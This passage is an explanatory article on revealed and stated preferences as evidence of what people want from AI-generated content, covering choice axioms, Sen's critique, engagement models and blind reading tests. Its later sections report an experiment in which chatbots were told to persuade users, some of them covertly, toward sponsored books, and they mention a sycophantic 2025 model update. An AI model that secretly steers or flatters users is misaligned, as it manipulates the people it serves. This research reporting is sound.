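# Revealed and Stated Preferences as Evidence of What People Want from AI-Generated Content

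## What are revealed and stated preferences?

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses among the available options. A stated preference is one that the person reports in words, ratings or hypothetical choices. Economists and market researchers use both to estimate what people want, and the two often differ. Writing, pictures and music generated by artificial intelligence (AI) have become a prominent example of this difference. Many people say they want human work, but they often choose AI work when researchers hide who made it.

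Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* found that in 2025 about three in four Americans wanted humans to create their news and entertainment, and two in three wanted humans to make their art. But in August 2026, Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* described research in which readers struggled to tell AI-written stories from human ones and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, also from August 2026, covered research from Cambridge University Press on whether readers can tell the difference, which likewise found that they cannot.

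Poll answers and story ratings are both things people say, so a difference between them isn't simply a case of people saying one thing and doing another. People gave opinions about who should make things in the poll, and about particular stories in the ratings. Whether the two conflict depends on what each method can measure. The older of the two traditions in economics starts from purchases.

### Inferring preference from choice

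The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the revealed preference method in 1938. Economists at the time explained what people bought using utility, a number for how much satisfaction a person gets from something, which nobody could observe. Samuelson complained that even much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and tried to rebuild the theory of demand on what people visibly buy. The guiding principle, roughly as Border (2012) puts it in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, is that if someone chooses x when they could have chosen y, it is reasonable to infer that they like x at least as much as y.

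A lot hangs on "could have chosen". With purchases an observer can check it, because prices and spending show what else the buyer could afford. Let a bundle, x, be a list of how much of each good the person buys, and let p be the list of prices, so that p·x is the bundle's total cost. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, define the basic relation as follows. The bundle xₜ, which the person bought at prices pₜ, is directly revealed preferred to another bundle x if

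pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x

In words, x cost no more than what the person actually bought, so it was within reach and the person passed it up.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is a ban on reversals. For two different bundles x₁ and x₂, bought at prices p₁ and p₂ by someone who spends the whole budget each time,

if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂

If the person took x₁ when x₂ was affordable, then on the day they took x₂, x₁ must have been too expensive.

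Take a reader with 12 units of money to spend on essays. When human-written essays cost 2 each and AI-written ones cost 1, the reader buys 5 human essays and 2 AI essays. Then the prices swap, and the reader buys 2 human essays and 5 AI essays. Both purchases use up the budget, since 5×2 + 2×1 = 12 and 2×1 + 5×2 = 12. Now price each bundle on the other occasion:

- Before the swap, the bundle with 5 AI essays would have cost 2×2 + 5×1 = 9.
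- After the swap, the bundle with 5 human essays would have cost 5×1 + 2×2 = 9.

Each time, the reader could have bought the other bundle and had 3 units left over. The reader has therefore revealed a preference for the mostly human bundle over the mostly AI one, and also the reverse, which violates the weak axiom.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) mention in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a sensible buyer can fail tests of this family when every good comes in whole units, as essays do, because the leftover money may not buy anything. Here the leftover 3 units buy one more essay of each kind. Before the swap, the reader could have had 3 human and 6 AI essays, which is more of both than the 2 and 5 they chose later. The same is true after the swap, with human and AI essays reversed. The choices are therefore still contradictory for anyone who would rather have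 more essays than fewer.

One fixed ranking in which more is better could not have produced both purchases, but we can't tell from the purchases alone why the reader made them. The reader bought more of whichever kind was more expensive, so they may have taken a high price as a sign of quality. Their taste may also have changed between the two purchases.

### From single reversals to Afriat's theorem

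The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. Suppose a reader sees stories in pairs and picks the thriller over the romance, the romance over the ghost story, and the ghost story over the thriller. The reader has never reversed a choice, but no ordering from best to worst fits all three choices. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that choices can avoid direct reversals and still fit no ordering, and that choices that do fit one may fit several equally well.

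Hendrik Houthakker dealt with circles in 1950 by banning them at any length, in what economists call the strong axiom. The version most used today is slightly looser, because it lets a person be indifferent between bundles. Hal Varian named it the generalised axiom of revealed preference in 1982. Say that xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. The axiom is then

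if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ

If a chain of choices ranks xₜ at least as high as xₛ, the person must never have bought xₛ when xₜ was strictly cheaper.

Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain, that the observer knows what the person would buy at every possible price. Nobody ever has such data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked from a finite list of purchases and proved that the following statements are equivalent:

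- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There is a utility function, continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra units never become more valuable as they pile up), for which every bundle bought was the best one affordable.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

One can read uₜ as the utility the person got from purchase t and λₜ as the value to them of one more unit of money at that moment. A computer can search for such numbers quickly, which turned the theory into a practical test.

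In the essay example, the inequalities have no solution. Each time, the bundle the reader passed up was 3 units cheaper than the one chosen, so the inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Choices can also be more or less inconsistent. Afriat later suggested measuring how much of the budget an observer has to disregard before the contradictions go away, an approach that Dziewulski and colleagues include in their survey. For the essay reader, it is a quarter of the budget. If the budget is counted as 9 instead of 12, the bundle they passed up no longer costs strictly less than the budget. That is a large lapse, whereas a shopper who fails by one or two per cent is probably just a bit careless.

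The theorem assumes that, for any bundle, there is always a similar one the person would like slightly better. Without this assumption, every set of purchases would pass the theorem's test, because someone indifferent to everything may buy anything. The assumption seems harmless for petrol or bread, but it is less safe for essays and songs, because they take time to get through and a person can easily have had enough of them.

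### Consistency is not benefit

If the reader instead buys 12 AI essays before the swap, 6 after it, and no human essays either time, their choices satisfy every axiom above. There is no contradiction because 12 AI essays would have cost 24 after the swap, more than the reader could spend. The choices would satisfy the axioms whether the AI essays taught the reader a great deal or were a waste of time, and even if the reader had never noticed that human essays were for sale.

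Border gives a more extreme example, in which a person with a great fear of odd numbers chooses $1,001 over $1 but takes $2 when offered $1, $2 or $1,001. Both choices fit one stable ranking, so they are "rational" in the technical sense, though Border concedes that most sane people would call them irrational. Border also warns that people may not enjoy what they want, so a person who gets what they chose may be no better off.

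A person's normative preference is what is actually in their interest, whether or not their choices show it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) observe in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists usually assume revealed and normative preferences are the same, and that sometimes this is fine. The assumption works for a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But when a worker puts all their retirement savings into their employer's stock, the choice probably partly reflects confusion about risk. Defaults, inexperience, marketing and impatience can all lead people to choose against their interests.

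Much of the dispute is over where AI content falls between the ice cream and the retirement savings. Liking one paragraph more than another looks like choosing a flavour. But getting news or companionship from a machine for a year has consequences that build up slowly and that nobody can judge in advance, so a single choice is a much poorer guide to what people want in that case.

### Asking people what they want

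Stated-preference methods go the other way round and ask. The plainest is the survey. For Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, the polling organisation put a series of imaginary situations to 5,023 US adults in June 2025. One question asked people to imagine a painting they really liked and then to suppose they found out that AI had made it. The answers varied a good deal with the kind of work:

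| After learning that AI was involved | Would like it less | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A news article they felt informed by | 56% | 36% |
| A painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| A song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Young adults were the most negative age group. Among those under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%.

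These numbers are much milder than Ipsos's, even allowing for the different samples. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since Ipsos asked who should make entertainment, while Pew asked whether a song people already enjoy would get worse if they learned AI had made it. Someone can consistently say that humans should make entertainment and that the song wouldn't get worse, so a claim that people say they prefer human work should specify what they were asked. The Pew questions also ask people to predict their own reactions, which they may do badly.

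When people rate a story, they don't have to predict how much they would like it, because they have already read it. But a rating of, say, 5 out of 7 doesn't show how much they value the story relative to other things they care about, such as three dollars or twenty minutes of their time.

Researchers use contingent valuation to try to get that exchange rate by asking people for it. They describe a good and ask respondents either for their willingness to pay, which is the most money (or effort) they would give up to have it, or whether they would pay a specific price. Economists have used the method mainly for goods that aren't bought and sold, such as cleaner air or an unspoilt forest. A publisher could use it to ask how much more a subscriber would pay for a magazine written entirely by people.

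Conjoint analysis is less direct. Respondents choose repeatedly among made-up products that differ in several features at once, for example a human-written magazine at $8 against an AI-written one with twice as many articles at $5. The researcher then fits a formula to the choices, such as

value = a × (human author) + b × (number of articles) − c × (price)

where the human-author term is 1 for a human and 0 for an AI. The ratio a/c is the implied willingness to pay for a human author. If a comes out at 0.6 and c at 0.2 per dollar, the respondents are trading as if human authorship were worth $3. Since nobody asks them outright whether they value human writers, there is less temptation to give the respectable answer, though some temptation remains when the label sits there on every option.

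All of these methods share a weakness, which is that respondents don't spend real money. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. If a reader tells a survey that they would pay an extra $5 for human authorship, but at the checkout will pay at most an extra $2, the hypothetical bias is $3. People usually overstate what they would pay, because doing so costs them nothing and makes them look good, at least when the product seems worthy.

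### What each kind of evidence puts on offer

Studies of AI content rarely look like the essay budget. They use several kinds of evidence, which commentators tend to lump together as "what people prefer". In Samuelson's terms, these kinds differ in what the person could have chosen instead.

| Evidence | What the person does | Options on offer | What choosing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | Sees two pieces together and picks one | Those two pieces, usually without "neither" | Nothing |
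| A/B test | Uses the version that chance assigned to them | That version or leaving, never the other version | Time, sometimes money |
| Labelled rating | Scores a piece after learning who made it | Points on a scale, with no rival piece | Nothing |
| Payment | Buys or declines at a price | The piece or the money | Money or effort |
| Usage count | Goes about their life | Everything else they might have done, mostly unknown to the observer | Time, sometimes money |

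When a comparison has no "neither" option, someone who picks the AI poem from a pair has shown that they like it at least as much as the other poem, but not that they would read either one if they could close the page. If they find both dull, the forced choice records the less dull one as preferred. If they have no view, it records an arbitrary pick. Some designs add a button for a tie or for "both are bad", and their results are not directly comparable with those from designs that force a pick.

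In a side-by-side comparison, one person sees both versions and compares them. The comparison is blind if that person doesn't know who or what made each version. In an A/B test, which people often confuse with a side-by-side comparison, each user is randomly given one version, and the researcher later compares the groups on reading time, clicks or return visits. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour can be attributed to the version. The test measures the average effect on whatever the researcher chose to count, but it doesn't show how any individual user would rank the two versions.

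The two methods can disagree about the same readers. Suppose that out of every ten readers, seven would spend one minute longer on version A than on version B, while the other three would spend ten minutes longer on B. If each reader picks the version they would read for longer, A wins the side-by-side comparison by seven to three. But B wins an A/B test on reading time, by (3×10 − 7×1)/10 = 2.3 minutes per reader. Neither result is a mistake, because the side-by-side comparison counts every pick equally, however strong the preference, while reading time gives more weight to people who read for longer. People also spend time on things for reasons other than liking them.

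Labelled ratings isolate how much people respond to provenance, meaning who or what made a piece and how. Researchers show the same piece to different people, tell some that a human made it and others that an AI did, and compare the scores. The difference is called the label effect. It doesn't show whether anyone would choose the piece over something else.

Payments come closest to what Samuelson had in mind, because the buyer gives something up. But a single purchase only puts a lower bound on how much the buyer values the item. Someone who buys a print at $20 values it at $20 or more, and someone who declines values it at less. To find the actual figure, a researcher has to vary the price or run an auction.

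Usage counts are hard to read as preferences because we don't know what options people had. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. If people answered the pollster accurately, their behaviour changed, but the reason may be that they like the results, that their employers now expect it, or that their email program added an AI button. The figures also don't show what anyone wants to read. Repeated choices are ambiguous too. Border gives the example of a person in a cafeteria who has the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday. An observer could count three inconsistent choices from one menu, or a single sensible plan for a varied week. Similarly, a reader who alternates between human and AI stories could have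 inconsistent preferences or could want variety.

Side-by-side comparisons, which make up much of the evidence on AI content, are the hardest to classify because they fall somewhere between a statement and a purchase. The judge chooses between real pieces, which is better evidence than an opinion about an imaginary one. But the judge gives up nothing by choosing and often never has to live with the winner, whereas in the budget example, before the swap, each human essay meant going without two AI essays.

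The axioms are little help here either. If each judge makes only one pick, no judge can contradict themselves, so each judge's picks automatically pass any test of consistency. Pooling the picks can even create a contradiction that no individual holds. If three judges rank three stories, from best to worst, as K-L-M, L-M-K and M-K-L, the group prefers K to L, L to M, and M to K, each by two votes to one.

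## When does a choice fail to show what the chooser wants?

Someone's choices can be perfectly consistent and still be a poor guide to their interests, as when a worker puts all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances in which economists should suspect this problem: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and intertemporal choice, where drawbacks and benefits arrive at different times. Their evidence comes mostly from savings and investment. It applies to reading and watching by analogy, and the analogy fits some of the five circumstances better than others.

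### Five warning signs

Passive choice means accepting whatever happens by default. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan at six months. The switch raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points, so for at least half of the employees the default determined whether they enrolled. Their enrolment is therefore poor evidence of whether they wanted a pension. People stay with a default partly because they keep putting off the change, and partly because they take it as advice from someone who has thought it through.

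Video sites start the next clip automatically, and search engines put an AI-written summary above the links. A person who reads the summary and stops there has chosen it much as the new employees chose their pension. The company can count these readers, but it can't tell from the count how many would have asked for a summary.

Complexity makes people delay, avoid options that are hard to evaluate, and choose more randomly. Beshears and colleagues report that every ten extra funds on a savings plan's menu were associated with a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. At two firms, offering employees a single ready-made option raised participation by 10 to 22 points, even though the other options remained available. Readers facing thousands of titles are in a similar position, and cheap AI writing adds to the number. They may settle for the next book in a familiar series, or for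 one they can judge from its first paragraph, and pass over a difficult novel just because it takes so long to tell whether it's good.

The third sign is a lack of personal experience. People learn what suits them from feedback. Someone who pays a late fee on a rented video learns to return the next one on time, but nobody can practise retirement. People also learn little from other people's losses. When Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt and wiped out their employees' holdings of company stock, workers at other firms did little to reduce their own. With content, feedback is quick on some questions and almost absent on others. A reader knows within twenty pages whether a thriller is boring, but after three years of getting their news from AI they may not know whether they are worse informed.

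As an example of marketing's influence on choice, Beshears and colleagues point to funds that track the same stock index but charge fees differing by a factor of about ten. Branding explains part of this range, but extra services don't. They are less sure that marketing misleads people who buy soft drinks. Some people prefer the taste of Pepsi in a double-blind test but still buy Coke, and that may be what they want if drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good. An author's name on a cover, or a label saying a human wrote the book, could likewise sway buyers without benefiting them or add to their enjoyment.

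A blind comparison removes several of these problems because the judge has to make an active choice, sees only two pieces and can't see a brand. But it doesn't address the judge's lack of experience or the timing of costs and benefits.

### The book and the feed

People tend to give extra weight to the present, so the timing of costs and benefits affects what they choose. In the standard model of this present bias, immediate costs and benefits count in full, while those that arrive t periods later count for only β × δᵗ of their value. Here δ represents ordinary discounting, which grows with the delay, and β is an extra discount that applies equally to everything in the future.

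Beshears and colleagues take β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and consider an investment that costs 4 units of satisfaction and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Suppose the investment is an evening with a demanding book. The effort costs 4 that evening, and the next day the reader is glad of it to the value of 6. The alternative is an easy feed of short videos, which counts as zero. On Sunday, the reader plans Thursday evening. Both the effort and the reward are still in the future, so both are halved:

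−(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = +1

The book wins. On Thursday evening the effort is immediate and only the reward is halved:

−4 + (1/2 × 6) = −1

The reader now chooses the feed, although neither the book nor the feed has changed. With these numbers, the reader would stick to the plan only if β were at least 2/3.

This person would appear to prefer the book in a library's reservation records and the feed in an app's screen-time records. Beshears and colleagues conclude that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and that deciding between them requires a further assumption. Sunday's plan may be the mistake, because the reader isn't tired then and may be underestimating how hard the book will feel after a day's work. In that case, the true effort is more than 4.

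Quick comparisons of AI and human writing record the judge's immediate preference, because the judge picks one of two excerpts right after reading them. If human writing tends to demand more effort and pay off later, these comparisons will underrate it, just as they will underrate demanding AI writing.

### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that an observer can infer preferences from behaviour alone, even when the chooser has made no mistake. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993), he argues that the idea of choices being consistent in themselves is confused, because an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

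Suppose a colleague is giving away a novel and a magazine. A polite reader takes the magazine to avoid taking the only novel. The next day the colleague offers two novels and a magazine, and the same reader takes a novel. Both choices make sense to an observer who knows about the reader's manners. Without that knowledge they look inconsistent, because adding a second novel shouldn't make the first one better than the magazine.

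Sen's earlier essay *Rational fools* criticises "definitional egoism", the habit of describing people as always maximising their own utility unless they are inconsistent. A person may pay for a local newspaper they find dull because they think the town needs reporters, but on that definition they must enjoy it more than whatever else the money could buy. Their purchase shows something about what they value, but it is weak evidence about what they like to read. Similarly, people may well buy human work out of duty and read AI work for pleasure, or the other way round.

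Sen also sees a problem with the word "revealed". *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* summarises his point that behaviour can reveal a preference only if there is an inner state to reveal, and that it's then an open question whether the behaviour expresses that state or serves some hidden purpose. For example, a commuter may carry a Booker Prize winner on the train because they are reading it, or because they want other passengers to think they are.

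Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concedes that modern versions of the theory escape part of Sen's criticism. Why each customer buys doesn't much matter for predicting how markets respond to prices. Hédoin thinks the criticism still holds outside consumer choice and market dynamics, especially where people's preferences are incomplete, meaning they don't rank some pairs of options at all. With art, for example, a reader may have no view on whether an elegy is better than a comic sketch.

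### When more engagement leaves people worse off

Online platforms infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale, and usually treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

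Their model divides the user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. A session works like this:

- Each item is worth v to system 2 on average, for as long as system 2 is still interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
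- Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
- With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't hooked.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of items a user consumes in a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

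The first term is how many items system 2 wanted, and the second is how many more the user consumes after that. The average net benefit to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 knows what its sessions are usually like, and stays away altogether if this figure is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 1/2, the user always wants two items. The results for different levels of moreishness are as follows:

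| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

If a platform tried these versions in turn, engagement would triple, and then the user would leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, engagement is highest exactly where the user's net benefit has fallen to zero. The user is then worse off than with less moreish content but, if system 2 judges its sessions correctly, no worse off than without the platform. Real users may not judge their sessions correctly.

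Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 1/2 to 5/6, because the content holds system 2's interest for longer, the user again consumes six items on average, but the net benefit is 12. The platform sees an average of six items per session in both cases, so it can't tell from session length alone whether it is serving what the paper calls chips or salad.

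Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over five messages would have the same effect. In their analysis, engagement is a reasonable guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. News feeds and entertainment apps probably don't meet those conditions, though nobody can check this from session lengths.

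The paper's result is theoretical, with no data on real users. It is interesting because the platform in the model tries to make its users happy but fails by misreading their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare online platforms to a host who can bioengineer the chips, because platforms have so much content to select from. A platform that generates its content with AI doesn't have to wait for someone else to make the right content.

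### Why more data cannot settle the matter

The model gives a clear answer about what the user wants because it assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count. No amount of data on the user's behaviour could establish that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. The paper considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer is used to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. This requires inferring both a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and errors.

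Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. Take a reader who opens the feed every evening. The following accounts all fit perfectly:

- The reader wants the feed and is good at getting what they want.
- The reader wants to avoid the feed and always does the opposite of what would serve them.
- The reader doesn't care either way, and opens the feed whatever their goals are.

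These accounts also predict the same behavior on every future evening. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this sort of ambiguity, even though most people would call the reader who sabotages themselves every night a contrived explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A realistic account of a person needs a long program because it has to include many human biases, while the three accounts above need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Any realistic account also has a mirror image, with the wants and the planner both reversed, that is hardly longer. The argument depends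 on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

So an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which the behaviour itself can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they don't consider them all equally reasonable. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions. Traditional revealed preference theory also makes one, that people make no systematic errors. This assumption is simple and often good, but a click is no more evidence for it than for the view that system 2 choices better reflect what people want.

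### Confounds, manipulation and changed preferences

A choice is confounded when something other than preference affects it, intentionally or not. A judge may pick a story because it came first or is longer. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them, which was partly what went wrong with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025. Researchers can often deal with a confound by varying it. If swapping the order of two stories changes the winner, the order affected the choice.

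A choice is manipulated when someone else arranges what the chooser sees or hears to get the choice they want. One test for manipulation by a salesperson is to take the salesperson away, or tell the customer what is going on, and see whether the customer still makes the same choice. This works better than varying the order of the options, which won't expose a good salesperson, who adapts to whatever the customer says. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own goals. That seems right, but it means an observer has to know something about those goals before calling anything manipulation.

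In other cases, the choice accurately reflects what the person wants now, but the system has changed what they want. Somebody who watches short videos for a year may lose the patience for long films and then sincerely prefer short videos. Taking the videos away might not restore the old preference, and asking the person wouldn't reveal the change, so a researcher needs a measurement from before it started. Such changes aren't necessarily bad, since music teachers also change what their students like. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out this possibility by assuming that users who are drawn into long sessions want the same thing at the end as at the beginning.

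### An experiment with a chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer someone's choice of book. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to each choose a book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better suited to the reader than the others.

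About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. In the first chatbot condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third kept this instruction, but participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In the fourth, the chatbot was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

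After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below gives the average share of correct guesses, counting people who reported no bias as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Correctly spotted promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
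| Search engine | 22.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Secretly persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 38.2% | 9.5% |

If people picked at random, the first column would show 20%. Talking to a neutral chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to sell made a very large difference. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading one changed at least about a third of people's choices. The labels and the warning lowered its success by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

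The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, while they gave the other books caveats, warnings, or flat descriptions that offered no reason to read them. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this treatment was more lopsided. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, but a causal effect is plausible. Customers would also find it hard to notice the bias in a lukewarm description, because it seems honest.

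People who had been steered were about as satisfied as everyone else. Chatbot users rated the overall experience 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5, with the same score for the persuading and neutral chatbots, while search engine users rated it 3.8. Confidence that the book was a good fit was about 3.8 in every condition, with no significant differences. Those who had talked to a persuading chatbot also kept their books about as often as the others did. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, arguing that people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

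That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Participants answered these questions minutes after choosing, before they had read a page and with the sales pitch still fresh in their minds. The pitch could also have influenced their keep-or-cash decision. The experiment has no evidence of how participants felt about reading the books, because the researchers ran into logistical problems after collecting the data and paid out the price of each book instead of sending it. The ratings are therefore evidence only of how people feel when they buy a book.

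The dollar offer also shows that a choice can be weak evidence of what someone wants. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, but in every condition more than 60% of participants preferred $1 to the book they had just picked from thousands. The picks alone would have suggested that all 2,012 participants wanted their books.

Finally, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. The 1.2-point fall with the search engine could be due to chance. Of the 404 people who used the openly persuading chatbot without labels, 26 switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched the other way. Some who gave up the book may have decided it wasn't so good, and others may have been annoyed at the trick.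 Most people who had chosen the book still kept it. Either the chatbot had talked them into something they were happy with, or it had changed what they wanted, at least temporarily, and a single session can't show which.

### The case for trusting choices

Many economists still rely on choices despite these problems, in large part because they distrust the alternative. If people's choices don't settle what is good for them, someone else has to decide, and that person may be guided by their own tastes, such as a preference for novels over feeds.

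*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is a well-known defence of choice-based economics that was circulating by 2006. In a critical summary, the economics website Econlib (2006) says the best parts build on the sensible observation that one field's findings can't contradict another's if the two fields are about entirely different things. For example, a brain scan showing that people get no pleasure from their feeds wouldn't refute a theory that only predicts which app they will open. The Econlib reviewer complains that Gul and Pesendorfer push this separation much too far. Another reply, *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that ordinary economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed through any choice procedure.

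A publisher doesn't need a theory of readers' minds to predict that people who keep picking AI-written stories will go on doing so. But these choices don't show that the readers are better off, and much of the public argument over AI content is about whether they are.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) is a more modest defence. Thoma accepts that an observer can't do without mental states altogether, since the description of the options depends on what the person believes, but argues that the theory needs them nowhere else and that preference itself can still be a pattern in behaviour. The description matters for AI content. A reader who picks a machine-written story believing that a person wrote it has, as far as they know, chosen "a story by a person", so their pick is poor evidence that they would choose a story by a machine.

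The worry about paternalism is sharpest when economists try to reconstruct what people would want if they reasoned correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach assumes a rational person trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to believe such a person exists. System 2 in the Kleinberg model looks a lot like that trapped person. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If these hidden preferences are supposed to be real mental states, then people must be acting against their own better judgement whenever they are inconsistent, which isn't believable. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have nothing to do with what the person wants now.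 Thoma's example is someone who would have no wish to read or learn if they already knew everything, which is no reason to take away the books they want now.

Thoma's own solution, which follows the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts all of a person's choices except those that are clearly mistakes. For instance, if a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because they wrongly believe that the pies contain meat, the analyst can ignore that choice. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person's pick varies with something like the options' positions on a cafeteria counter, the analyst leaves open which is better.

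This rule is cautious and settles fewer cases than either side would like. An analyst couldn't use it to decide whether a book or a feed is better for a reader who plans on Sunday to read the book but opens the feed on Thursday. The analyst could disregard a reader's choice of an AI story if the reader falsely believed a friend had written it, because there is evidence of the mistake apart from the choice itself. But the analyst couldn't dismiss a preference for AI stories merely because the stories are shallow. Beshears and colleagues are more willing to question choices, and propose six methods for estimating people's real interests, though they consider none ideal.

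The bookselling experiment is a hard case for the rule. When the chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books, its customers mistook a sales pitch for neutral advice, so an analyst could reasonably discard their choices. That reason doesn't apply to the customers who got the warning and saw the labels, yet 55.5% of them still chose a sponsored book.

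## What do people pick when they do not know which piece a machine made?

In blind tests on short texts, general readers usually split about evenly between human and AI writing or lean towards the AI. Readers with literary training tend to prefer the human writing, but in one large study they switched to preferring the AI writing after researchers trained the AI on a single author's books. Nearly all the evidence comes from texts of a few hundred words or less, and several of the tests are informal. How often readers pick the AI also depends heavily on which passages the organisers use.

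Some of these tests ask people to rate pieces one at a time instead of picking from a pair, so their average scores may not match how often people would pick each piece.

### Poems and pictures in 2024

Two tests from 2024 are a common starting point, though the models in them are now long out of date. In one, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave people, most of whom had little background in poetry, a mix of poems by famous poets and AI imitations. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* reports that participants were right about who had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems more favourably, as long as they weren't told which ones were AI.

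People who see no difference should score about 50%. A score reliably below that means they noticed a difference and misread it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, so non-experts found them easier to enjoy, and that these readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

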